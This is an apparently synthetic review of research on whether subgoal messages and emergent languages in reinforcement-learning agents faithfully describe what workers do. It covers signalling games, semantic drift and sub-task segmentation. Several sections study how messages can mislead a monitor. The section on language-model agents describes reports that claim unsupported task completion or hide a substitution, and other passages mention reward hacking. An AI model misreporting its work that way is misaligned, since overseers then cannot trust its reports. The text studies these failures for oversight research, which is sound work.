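# Faithfulness of Emergent Language and Subgoal Messages in Reinforcement Learning Agents

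## Subgoal messages between agents and what makes them faithful

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by reward. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that is high when things go well, but nobody shows it the right action. Training increases the expected total reward by adjusting the agent's policy, the rule that turns each observation into probabilities over the possible actions. The total is usually a discounted sum, Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

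Long tasks are hard to learn this way, because hundreds of steps may pass before any reward arrives. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a library of sub-policies, each governing a stretch of behaviour, and a mechanism that decides which one runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a flat agent, which picks its next elementary action, with a hierarchical agent, which picks a skill or a subgoal and leaves the steps to a lower level. In 1993, Dayan and Hinton gave this division the name feudal reinforcement learning, which *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021) summarizes as managers setting tasks and workers trying to accomplish them. A sub-task is a stretch of behaviour directed at one intermediate result, such as fetching a key, and a subgoal message tells the worker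 which result to bring about.

*Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (2019) describes a common two-level setup. Every H steps, the manager's policy π_M reads the observation o_t and samples a subgoal, g_t ~ π_M(o_t). At each step in between, the worker's policy samples an action, a_t ~ π_W(o_t, g_t). The manager learns from the task reward summed over those H steps, while the worker earns a separate reward for reaching the subgoal. Because the manager is rewarded for task performance, it can learn to send any signal that produces a good result, regardless of how a human would interpret that signal. The worker receives o_t as well as g_t, so its policy may come to depend on the observation alone.

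Agents of equal rank in a multi-agent team may also have a channel for sending each other symbols. They act in the same environment, each with its own partial view, and often share a reward. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which sending a symbol carries no reward penalty and has no direct effect on the environment, so a message can change the reward only through what the receiver does with it.

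### Three sources of messages

Some agents invent their own code, called an emergent language, during training. The symbols start with no meaning and no rules of use, and both form while the agents play (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*). A person who wants to read such a code therefore has no known meanings or rules to start from.

Other agents begin with human language and then learn from reward. *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), calls this route acquisition and the earlier one evolution. For subgoals, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, used language from people solving long tasks in a simulated 3D world to shape the space of subgoals. Their agents did better than both agents that copied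 expert behaviour and hierarchical agents without that human data. *SCOPE* (2025), a planning method for text environments, also starts with data, pretraining the manager to propose subgoals and then using reinforcement learning to tune it on how often the final goal is reached. Rewarding results in the second stage may shift words away from their human meaning, a problem called semantic drift. Lazaridou and Baroni give the example of agents that produce fluent English in which "dogs" could refer to cats.

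Latent messages consist of a model's internal numbers. In the Director agent, which *DHP* (2025) describes, the manager predicts subgoals in a compressed numerical space that a neural network has learned. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) does something similar with language models, using a small adapter to feed the sender's last hidden states, the vectors from which it would otherwise choose its words, into the receiver's input. "Latent" describes the form of the message, and either reward or direct supervision can train such a channel. In both cases, the messages contain no words to look up, and Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel in effect merges two agents into one large network.

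### The key and the door

Suppose a manager sees a room with a key on the floor and a locked door, and sends a worker either message A or message B. The worker then either fetches the key or opens the door. An observer logs 50 episodes with each message. The worker fetched the key in 48 of the episodes with A and opened the door in 47 of the episodes with B. The observer writes a dictionary that translates A as "fetch the key" and B as "open the door", which matches what the worker did in 95 of the 100 episodes.

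That looks like a success. It still leaves most of the following open:

1. Information: does the message carry information about the sub-task?
2. Use: does the worker act on it?
3. Meaning: does it mean what a human reader takes it to mean?
4. Omission: does it leave out part of what the worker does?

Lowe and colleagues use two standard terms that bear on the questions of information and use. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, and positive listening means that another agent's message changes what the receiver does. Positive signalling is a weaker property than carrying information about the sub-task. A manager whose messages tracked only the colour of the walls would qualify, though nobody could tell from them whether the worker was after the key. Peters and colleagues accept a looser sense of positive listening that includes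 a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it. The stricter sense is more useful here because the question is about behaviour.

A message can be informative even if the agent receiving it ignores it. If the worker can see whether it is already holding the key, it can choose its next action from that alone. It could then ignore the manager completely, and the log would look the same. Lowe and colleagues found a similar case in 2019 with two agents that exchanged symbols before playing one-round games whose payoffs changed at random. One agent's messages predicted its own next move, but changing the message had next to no effect on the other player in 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the larger ones. The link between the sender's message and its move was just as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery. The link was a by-product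 of the architecture, in which the same network layers fed both the message and the move, and it largely disappeared when the researchers separated the networks.

The same failure has appeared in a system much larger than those tiny games. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller in which a planner issues waypoints (a target position, a gripper state and a duration) and an executor turns them into movement. They erased the target position while holding the images, the instruction and the random noise fixed. The executor's actions changed by only 0.6% as much as they would have with a fresh draw of noise, and success over 500 simulated trials did not fall. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281% on the same scale, so the executor was evidently getting the task from the images and the instruction. It did respond somewhat to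 the duration, at 19%, which shows that a worker can follow one part of a message and ignore another. This system is similar to the key room but not an exact match, because it learned from demonstrations and its messages are coordinates. With a redesigned executor, erasing the target lowered success by 7.4 percentage points, which means the original design was at fault.

**Use without the expected meaning.** Suppose the worker does obey A, but the key was on the left and the door on the right in all 100 episodes. A then sends the worker left, and reading it as "get the key" fails once the key is moved. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2018 experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni trained two agents to pick out photographs of objects from about 500 categories, with one agent sending a symbol and the other choosing the picture. The trained agents did nearly as well on blobs of random noise.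 The receiver clearly used the symbols, but a reader who took one to mean "dog" would have been wrong, because the code probably compared shallow visual features of the two images.

More recent work shows that agents can use latent messages that people haven't interpreted. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question and let them exchange four vectors at a time. They trained the channel with supervision rather than reward. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages and 80.8% with them, but fell to 46.8% when the receiver got a message made for a different question, so the content of the messages mattered. Gazzaev and colleagues don't claim that the vectors form a human-readable language, and how they would translate into English remains an open question.

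Grounding is a stable link between a message and something in the world, such as an object, a place or an action. The symbol that sends the worker left is grounded in a direction, although the observer assumed it referred to an object. Peters and colleagues note that an emergent language could rest on concepts of its own, and that such grounding is hard to measure because the available measures come from human languages.

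**The expected meaning with something left out.** Finally, suppose A means "fetch the key" wherever the key lies, and the worker fetches it but smashes a crate on the way. The channel could not have conveyed this, because two messages can distinguish only two cases, and a worker with three or more kinds of behaviour will always do things that the code cannot express. Human language can express more, but its messages can still leave things out. In a 2020 experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, agents pretrained on English played a picture game for reward and came to use "Mike has a hat" to mean that Mike has a yellow hat. An English reader gets a true sentence but misses the colour. This could also be classed as wrong meaning, but omission seems the better category because the literal reading is true.

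### What "faithful" requires

A message is faithful if, under a stated interpretation, it names the sub-task actually performed and would differ if the sub-task differed. The second condition excludes a manager that sends A every time. Its messages are correct whenever the worker happens to fetch the key, but they carry no information about which sub-task the worker performed. The interpretation must be stated because the same message can be faithful under one reading and unfaithful under another. For example, in the room with the movable key, A is faithful when read as "go left" and unfaithful when read as "fetch the key". Omission is a separate matter, since a message can name the sub-task correctly and still leave out the crate.

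Writers use "faithfulness" in two senses, only one of which requires that the worker use the message. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which can be judged from the text and the action, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the action come about through the text. The paper shows that consistency between text and action is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, because a policy can write a consistent text and compute the action by a route that bypasses it. The definition above is behavioural, so it can count a message as faithful when manager and worker merely respond to the same cues. Whether the worker uses the message must therefore be established separately.

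Foutter and colleagues also distinguish both kinds from usefulness. They had an annotator judge 200 driving scenes before and after a model was trained with reinforcement learning to reduce driving error. The driving often improved even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The study covers only one model and one annotator, but the result is unsurprising because training that scores only the outcome puts little direct pressure on the text.

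### Instructions and reports

An instruction comes before the behaviour and should cause it, whereas a report describes the behaviour. The manager's A is an instruction. If the worker sent a message saying it had fetched the key, that would be a report.

Suppose the manager selects the key as the subgoal and sends A, but the worker opens the door. A was sincere as an instruction because it matched the subgoal the manager had selected, but it is false as an account of what happened. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the same gap for robot models, between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow. Closing the gap here requires changing the worker, since making the manager more honest would not help.

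*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines unfaithful reporting for language-model agents that carry out a task and then report on it. One yes-or-no judgement, φ_exec, records whether the execution record supports the claim that the agent completed the task as required. Another, φ_report, records whether the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when φ_exec < φ_report, meaning that it claims or strongly implies a completion the record does not support. An agent that admits failure is therefore faithful. An agent that used a substitute source is faithful if it disclosed the substitution, but not if it let the user think it had met the original requirement. The definition leaves out the opposite error, in which an agent completes a task without reporting it. That omission would be a mistake for someone guarding a door, who needs to know if an agent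 opens the door without reporting it.

Team members' messages about their own next move, like those in the matrix games, fall in between. Like instructions, they come before the behaviour, but the sender carries it out itself.

Most manager-and-worker channels are one-way. Peters and colleagues warn that languages from one-way speaker and listener set-ups tend to become little more than directives, without even basic exchange of information. In the key room, the worker cannot send anything back, so the observer's log contains 100 instructions and no reports. Anyone who reads the log as a record of what happened is assuming that the worker obeyed.

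### What a monitor needs to know

Lowe and colleagues thought that understanding agents' language might be essential for humans to monitor them, and Xu and colleagues observe that users increasingly read an agent's final report instead of the full record of its work. Both make it tempting to monitor agents through their messages alone.

Suppose a person who sees only the channel has to keep the door shut, and an alarm goes off whenever B is sent. If B carries no information about the sub-task, the alarm is useless. If B is informative but the worker ignores it, the alarm still predicts what the worker will do as long as manager and worker react to the same things in the room. However, blocking B or replacing it with A won't stop the worker from going to the door. If the worker obeys B but B means "go right", the alarm will miss a door in the left wall. And if B means precisely "open the door",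 the alarm won't go off when the worker, sent for the key, climbs out through a window. The log's 95 matches in 100 are good grounds for ruling out the first case, but the log would look the same in the other three.

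## What signalling games show about rewarded messages

Meaning is hard to study in the key room because the worker can see the room and may not need the manager. The philosopher David Lewis described a game in 1969 that avoids this problem. Each round begins in one of N states, chosen at random. A sender sees the state and sends one of N signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of N actions. Each state has exactly one right action, and both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver takes it and 0 otherwise.

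In the key room, the equivalent is a worker that sees only the manager's message. The team needs either the key or the door, chosen at random, and the manager sends A or B. If the pair does better than a worker that always makes the same choice, the messages must carry information and the worker must be using it, but this doesn't show what the messages mean.

### Why reward cannot pick the human meaning

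Write I(m | o) for the probability that the manager sends message m on observing o, and E(a | m) for the probability that the worker takes action a on receiving m. If p(o) is the probability of each observation, the expected reward is

J = Σ p(o) I(m | o) E(a | m) R(o, a),

summed over all observations, messages and actions. The last factor, R(o, a), depends on what the manager saw and what the worker did. It does not depend on m.

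Swapping the two messages in both policies leaves J unchanged. The manager now sends B wherever it used to send A, and the worker treats B as it used to treat A, so every term of the sum reappears under the other label. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the result for two states, where there are two perfect codes and either can emerge because the signals start out arbitrary. With N states there are N! perfect codes (6 for three states, over 3.6 million for ten), and at most one matches a given human dictionary.

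Lewis wanted this result. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) explains that he introduced the games as a model in which the meaning of a signal is purely conventional. A convention has alternatives that would have served as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of Americans driving on the right. This is a problem for anyone trying to read the messages. Longer training or a larger network won't help, since the human code and its swapped version earn exactly the same reward. If agents end up with the human meaning, something other than this reward caused it, such as the starting point, human data, a partner that does not change, or an extra reward for using particular words.

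### Pooling

The players can also fail to develop a code. Suppose that the team needs the key and the door equally often. The average rewards are then:

| | Worker: A → key, B → door | Worker: A → door, B → key | Worker ignores the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: A for key, B for door | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Manager: B for key, A for door | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Manager always sends the same message | ½ | ½ | ½ |

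The bottom right cell is a pooling equilibrium. The manager ignores the state, the worker ignores the message, and neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. The messages carry no information, but the pair still earns half the maximum.

With two equally likely states, pooling does not last. Huttegger and colleagues modelled large populations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. A few players who share a working code earn ½ against the pooling majority and 1 with each other, so they spread. Almost every starting population reached a perfect code. With three states, about 4.7% of starting points ended in partial pooling instead. For example, if the third job is pulling a lever, the manager might send A for both the key and the door and use the other two signals for the lever. The pair then earns ⅔, and A means "key or door", so translating it as "fetch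 the key" would be too specific.

Learning from reward can get stuck in the same way. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied players who choose each option with probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. Earlier work had proved that such players reach a perfect code when there are two states. Hu and colleagues proved that in larger games the expected reward still rises on average, but the pair may settle on a code in which one signal covers several states or several signals cover one. In one of their examples, the pair earns only 80% of the maximum reward.

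Pooling becomes more likely when some states are more common than others, as the simulations in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* confirm. If the team needs the key in 90% of episodes, a worker who always fetches it earns 0.9 on average without any communication, which leaves little reward for developing a code.

### How a worker can lose the right meanings

Unlike the signals discussed so far, those in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) have a prior meaning. A manager sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends a worker the message "push red" or "push blue". The worker then pushes a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

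Each agent has one parameter. θI is the probability that the manager names the right button, and θE is the probability that the worker pushes the button named. The worker starts with the human meanings if θE is initially above ½. They define semantic drift as training then taking θE below ½, so that the worker usually pushes blue on hearing "push red".

The pair can succeed in two ways. Either the manager names the right button and the worker obeys, or the manager names the wrong one and the worker does the opposite. The expected reward is therefore

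J = θIθE + (1 − θI)(1 − θE).

Differentiating with respect to θI gives θE − (1 − θE) = 2θE − 1, and the same step for θE gives 2θI − 1. Up to a constant factor, then,

∂J/∂θI ∝ θE − ½ and ∂J/∂θE ∝ θI − ½.

Each agent's learning depends on the other's current behaviour. The manager moves towards correct English if the worker obeys more than half the time, and the worker becomes more obedient if the manager is right more than half the time. If only one of these rates starts above ½, one rises while the other falls.

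Let x = θI − ½ and y = θE − ½. The reward becomes ½ + 2xy, which shows the swap symmetry because it is unchanged when x and y both change sign. In the limit of very small learning steps, and with the constant factor set to 1, x changes at rate y and y changes at rate x. Their sum x + y then grows in proportion to e^t, while their difference shrinks in proportion to e^−t. The sum keeps its initial sign and eventually becomes much larger in magnitude than the difference. This gives Proposition 1, which states that θE goes to 0 if θI + θE < 1 at the start. If θI + θE > 1 at the start, both parameters go to 1 and the messages keep their human meanings.

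Take a worker that starts at θE = 0.7, which is right more often than not, and a manager that starts at θI = 0.2. The sum is 0.9. Solving the equations gives θE = ½ − 0.05e^t + 0.25e^−t and θI = ½ − 0.05e^t − 0.25e^−t until one of them reaches 0:

| Time t | Manager θI | Worker θE | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
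| 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 2.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The manager improves at first, from 0.20 to 0.28, because the worker still obeys it more than half the time. But the worker is changing faster, and once it obeys less than half the time, the manager's figure starts to fall too. By the end, the worker pushes the blue button every time the manager sends "push red". The message carries full information and the worker relies on it completely, but its English reading is always false. The reward never falls, so nobody watching the reward curve would notice anything wrong.

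If the worker had stayed fixed at 0.7, the manager would have reached θI = 1 with the English intact, but the reward would have stopped at 0.7. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) similarly concludes that, in larger systems, a fixed listener largely prevents drift, though a speaker can still drift by exploiting quirks in the listener's behaviour.

Under Proposition 1, a worker that starts above ½ can drift only if the manager starts below ½, meaning the manager names the wrong button more often than the right one. If every pair of starting values with θE above ½ were equally likely, a quarter of them would lead to drift.

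### One worker with two managers

Jacob and colleagues then added a second task with the opposite reward, so that blue is right for the triangle and red for the square. Each task has its own manager, and both managers share one worker. θ1 and θ2 are the probabilities that the first and second managers, respectively, send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The managers use English correctly when θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0.

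The expected reward is proportional to

θ1θE + (1 − θ1)(1 − θE) + θ2(1 − θE) + (1 − θ2)θE.

Up to a shared constant, the gradients are θE − ½ for θ1, ½ − θE for θ2, and θ1 − θ2 for θE. Suppose that the managers start alike, so that θ1 = θ2. The worker then feels no push in either direction. If θE is above ½, though, θ1 starts to rise and θ2 starts to fall, which makes θ1 − θ2 positive and pushes θE up. That in turn drives the managers further apart, and nothing in the equations ever reverses the process. Until a parameter reaches 0 or 1, the solution is

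θE(t) = ½ + (θE(0) − ½) cosh(t/√2),

where cosh is a function that equals 1 at t = 0 and only grows from there. The managers' starting value does not appear in it. This is Proposition 2: a worker that starts above ½ keeps its meanings, however its two identical managers begin.

With the earlier numbers, θE = 0.7 and both managers at 0.2, the worker's value rises to about 0.85 by the time θ2 reaches 0, and all three agents end up using correct English. The second task keeps the worker from drifting, as it would have with the first manager alone.

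This result depends heavily on the assumption that the managers start alike. Because the tasks are opposites, a shared value of 0.2 means that the first manager names the wrong button 80% of the time while the second names the right one 80% of the time, so their errors cancel exactly. If instead θ1 = 0.2 and θ2 = 0.8, both managers are wrong 80% of the time. The worker's gradient is then negative from the start, and solving the same equations shows θE falling from 0.7 to 0. For a worker starting at 0.7, drift occurs when θ2 exceeds θ1 by more than about 0.28.

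This is expected from the symmetry argument. If all three agents swap the two messages, the total reward over both tasks is unchanged, so the backwards code is still as good as the human one. The second task does change which starting points lead to which code.

### What the proofs leave open for large networks

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that using one parameter per agent builds in the assumption that different signals should trigger different behaviour, and they leave more complex agents and message spaces to future work. Their manager cannot send "push red" regardless of what it observes, and their worker cannot learn to respond correctly to one message but not the other. Neither proposition covers agents with a separate probability for each observation or message, which would make both behaviours possible and bring back the pooling strategies in the table above.

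With only two messages, a word that loses its meaning must take on the opposite one, but words in a larger vocabulary can drift more gradually. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained small networks on human colour words and then rewarded a speaker and listener for picking out the right colour chip. They measure drift as the distance between the agents' typical example of a word and the human one, so "green" can move a little without coming to mean "red". They also report that reward tends to strengthen words that already work, while rare ones disappear or merge into broader categories. Showing the agents more examples of rare words before the reward stage reduced drift. This agrees with Proposition 1 that a strong start matters, but the two-message model cannot represent the loss of a word absorbed by its neighbour.

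Without the blindfold, the pressure that drives both propositions weakens or vanishes. The game also gives both players the same reward, unlike set-ups with a separate reward for the worker. When players' interests can differ, even some families of games with two states, two signals and two actions have pooling as their only equilibrium without randomised choices, as *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) sets out.

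Drift can occur in practice even when the manager is well trained. Proposition 1 predicts no drift when both agents start above ½, yet Jacob and colleagues found it in the strategy game MiniRTS, where the manager and worker had both first learned from human play. That manager did not start out using most of its words backwards, so the drift had some other cause.

The symmetry argument carries over to large networks better than the propositions do, because it assumes only that the reward doesn't depend on the message. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result for language models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for the final answer. The reasoning serves as the message, and the same network writes and reads it. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model gives less probability to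 text that people would write. Drift has an upper limit when the model is trained to imitate a fixed set of texts, but none when only the answer is rewarded, even if the expected reward never falls.

This measure captures much more than changes in meaning. A model that wrote perfect English but almost never used certain ordinary phrasings could score as badly as one that used "red" to mean blue. The theorem also concerns what reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller say explicitly that it does not show how much drift ordinary training produces.

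Their experiments offer limited evidence, from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. Other models tried to guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. For two of the three models tested, this was harder after reward training than after imitation training. The exception, Qwen, could already solve about 61% of the problems before training and showed virtually no difference. For the other two, models trained by reward in separate runs from the same starting model were also worse at reading each other's reasoning than models trained by imitation. This is roughly what would happen if many codes earn the same reward and chance decides between them, but text can also become harder to follow without any words changing meaning.

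## Identifying the sub-task an agent is performing

In the signalling games, the worker's whole behaviour was a single choice, so there was no doubt about what it had done. In a task lasting hundreds of steps, someone has to decide where one sub-task stops and the next begins, and what each was for. They have to do this without consulting the messages, since those are what is being tested. The observer in the key room skipped this step by writing "fetched the key" as if the log contained that description.

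Researchers can take sub-task labels from the rules of the environment, from people who watch the agent's behaviour, from algorithms that split that behaviour into segments, or from the agent's internal activations.

### Stages built into the environment

The simplest way to identify an agent's current sub-task is to use an environment that forces the agent to complete sub-tasks in a fixed order. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) uses a grid containing numbered types of item. The agent can pick up an item of type 3 only if it already has one of type 2, and one of type 2 only if it already has one of type 1. A program that applies these rules can always determine which stage the agent has reached, whatever messages the agent sent or received.

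The rules record what an agent completed, though, not what it was trying to do. In this grid, the agent automatically picks up the next item when it enters the item's square, so the record looks the same whether it went there on purpose or was crossing the square on the way to somewhere else. An agent that spends 40 steps looking for an item without finding it leaves no event in the record. Built-in stages therefore work well for checking a message such as "I have the key", but less well for checking "I am going for the key".

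### Human labels and the choice of level

People can label attempts as well as completions, because a viewer can often tell that an agent is heading for the key before it gets there, but this labelling takes a lot of work. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) notes that such labels are rarely available and describes a less laborious alternative, the task sketch, in which a person lists the sub-tasks in order but gives no times. An algorithm then estimates the boundaries between sub-tasks by aligning the list with the recorded behaviour.

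Annotators also have to choose a level of detail. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that going through a door may involve taking out a key, putting it in the lock and turning a handle, and that taking out the key breaks down further into muscle contractions. Each of these descriptions is correct. In the key room, the same 20 steps could be:

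- one sub-task: get through the door;
- two sub-tasks: fetch the key, then open the door;
- four sub-tasks: walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the door, unlock it.

A message that means "fetch the key" corresponds to the first of the two sub-tasks in the middle version, to none in the top version, and to two combined in the bottom version. Researchers therefore have to fix the level before comparing the labels with the messages. Otherwise, if they try enough levels, they will probably find one that fits.

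### Segmentation into options

An option is a policy with conditions for starting and stopping. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) divides it into three parts: an activation policy π(o | s) selects option o in state s, a sub-policy π(a | s, o) picks the actions while the option runs, and a termination policy decides when it ends. For example, a "fetch the key" option could start whenever the agent has no key and stop once it has one. An algorithm can search for options that would have produced a set of recorded states and actions. The points where one option ends and another begins then serve as the sub-task boundaries.

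Many sets of options can fit the same recording. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two extreme cases that reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly: a single option that covers the whole trajectory, and a new option at every step. Kipf and colleagues (2018) had guarded against these failures by setting a maximum number of segments and a preferred length for each. This helps, but the resulting segments then partly reflect these settings.

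Jiang and colleagues instead look for the decomposition with the shortest description. Its cost is

L = n × H(z),

where n is the average number of options per trajectory and H(z) is the entropy of the options, roughly the average number of bits needed to name one. Suppose an agent collects three objects, each drawn at random from ten kinds, and takes 16 steps. With a new option at every step and five equally common actions, the cost is 16 × log₂ 5, or about 37 bits. With one option per object it is 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits, so the formula correctly prefers the larger units.

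But treating each whole trajectory as one option takes the same 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), because there are 1,000 possible orders. Only a limit on the number of options, or a penalty for describing each one, distinguishes the two decompositions. Jiang and colleagues use a fixed number of options and acknowledge that they do not directly minimise the length of the model itself. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) also relies on a maximum number of skills chosen by the researchers.

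The method nevertheless did well in 2022 on a grid where an agent collects objects in a given order. If each pick-up counts as a true boundary, 90% of the boundaries it placed were correct, and it found 94% of the true ones. DDO and VTA, two older methods designed only to fit the data, found nearly all the true boundaries because they cut the trajectory at every step, so only 19% of their cuts were correct. All three methods reproduced the demonstrations, so a good fit is not evidence that the boundaries are right.

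An option's usefulness isn't good evidence that its boundaries are accurate either. When Jiang and colleagues forced DDO's options to last at least three steps, 26% of the boundaries it placed were correct, and it found 53% of the true ones. Its options tended to move towards objects and then stop at seemingly random places. Yet they helped an agent learn new three-object tasks about as well as the options with accurate boundaries did.

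*Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) places boundaries between sub-tasks using the errors of a model that predicts the agent's next action, an idea related to a psychological theory of how people split experience into events. A sudden detour around an obstacle might also cause an error, so a boundary found this way may not mark a change of sub-task. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, 2020) divides human demonstrations by clustering, then infers a reward function for each segment. The reward function suggests what the segment was for, which a boundary alone does not.

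### Reading subgoals from internal activations

An agent's early behaviour can fit more than one subgoal. If the key and the door are both to the left, the worker's first few steps look the same whichever one it is heading for. Its internal activations might indicate the subgoal sooner. Researchers can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a label such as the current subgoal from those activations.

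Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured squares in a set order. The networks learned to predict the experts' actions. The recordings did not include the experts' goals, but the researchers knew the true subgoal at every step because they had generated the recordings.

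In a grid world with four subgoals, the probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers of a six-layer network to about 50% around the middle. Random guessing would score about 25% if the subgoals were equally common. Some of the error is probably unavoidable, because an expert's first steps often fit several subgoals, and the probes gave the correct subgoal more weight as evidence built up. Still, the probes' labels are wrong about half the time, which makes them a poor standard for judging a message.

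A probe also needs correct labels for training, so it can extend existing labels to new trajectories but cannot replace them. In addition, these networks were predicting an expert's behaviour, so the probe decoded an estimate of the expert's subgoal rather than the subgoal of a worker that was itself acting.

**Steering with known subgoals.** A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly. For each subgoal g they trained a matrix U_g, while leaving the original network fixed, and used it to update the activation vector e at one layer:

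e ← e + U_g e.

Switching these matrices on in the right order let the network complete new tasks with a high success rate. In the grid world, the new task had twelve squares to visit, compared with six in the training tasks. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network. The probes could read the subgoal from the middle through the later layers, so a subgoal can be readable in a layer where changing it works poorly.

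**Discovering subgoals without labels.** In a second experiment, another network, called a metacontroller, produced a numerical code that set the matrix, and a gate decided when to replace the code. During training, the metacontroller could see the entire recording, including later steps, but not the subgoal labels. Its gate stayed mostly closed and opened when the true subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the resulting segmentation as "essentially perfect". This depended on keeping the original network fixed, because when they trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again.

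The agreement is meaningful because the labels weren't used in training, but it doesn't show that this is the only correct decomposition. In the grid world, a subgoal meant visiting two particular colours in succession, while for a simulated four-legged robot in the same study it meant visiting one. The grid-world colours always appeared in the same pairs during training, so a pair was a natural unit for the network to find, though "go to the first colour" would also accurately describe the first half of that subgoal.

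Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether the codes affected behaviour. They collected the codes active when the robot reached a given colour and inserted them in new layouts. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the success rate from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in the training data, inserting the code raised the rate from 10% to 24%.

These results show that the codes influence where the robot goes, although 64% of the attempts with the "go to blue" code still failed. The experiments do not establish that the network relies on the exact pattern the probe reads, because the researchers steered with separately trained matrices. Training a matrix to produce a behaviour could also have added an ability that the network lacked. However, the matrices generally worked better on new tasks when the original network had trained for longer,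 which suggests that they drew on something it had already learned.

### Labels that depend on the messages

The easiest way to label a segment is by the message sent during it, but this makes the test circular. Suppose the observer in the key room labels every step after message A as "fetching the key" and every step after message B as "opening the door". The messages will match the labels 100% of the time, even if the manager picks messages at random and the worker ignores them.

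The same mistake can take less obvious forms. An annotator might see the messages while watching the recording, or an algorithm might cut the trajectory wherever the manager sends a message. A researcher might train a probe with the messages as its labels. Options can also be circular if an option is defined only as "whatever the worker does after message A". Saying that option A is running then adds nothing to saying that the manager sent A.

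One way to check whether the labels are independent of the messages is to shuffle the messages between episodes and repeat the whole labelling procedure. If the labels are independent, the match rate should fall to about chance. If it stays at 100%, the labels came from the messages.

Calling a module a planner doesn't establish which sub-task an agent is performing. In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) built a system in which a planner generates goals, a coordinator routes them and four executors act on them. They intended it to make task decomposition interpretable and to detect reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward while failing at the real objective. But they did not compare the planner's goals with independently labelled sub-tasks, so the module names describe only the intended design.

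Sahoo and Junkin's paper concerns embodied agents, but they trained the system on 1,000 text samples and evaluated it on 50, with no physical or simulated task. They report 34% less reward hacking with 12 to 25 decomposition steps, but call the relationship "correlational, not causal" and suggest that limited model capacity could explain the pattern. They also describe interventions, with layers 3 to 7 the most sensitive, but do not report measured effects on any identified sub-task. They leave removing individual modules or attention heads for future work. The study therefore offers no causal evidence that a planner's goal determines which sub-task an executor performs, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues worked with known subgoals and measured changes in behaviour.

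### Scoring messages when the timing differs

Even with good labels, a message and a sub-task may cover different stretches of time. For example, a manager that sends a message every 8 steps, like the one in Ahuja and colleagues' agent with natural-language subgoals, might send A, meaning "fetch the key". The worker picks up the key after 3 steps and spends the other 5 going to the door. A describes only 3 of the 8 steps, or 37.5%, even though the worker followed the message.

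The score would have been higher if the manager had sent B, meaning "open the door", and the worker had behaved in the same way:

| Scoring rule | A: "fetch the key" | B: "open the door" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 8 steps described | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| First sub-task after the message | Match | No match |
| Sub-task at the eighth step | No match | Match |

Counting steps thus favours a message that skips what the worker did first. It makes more sense to score an instruction against the first sub-task the worker begins after receiving it. A report should be compared with the sub-task that has just ended, or with the current one if the report is meant to describe that one.

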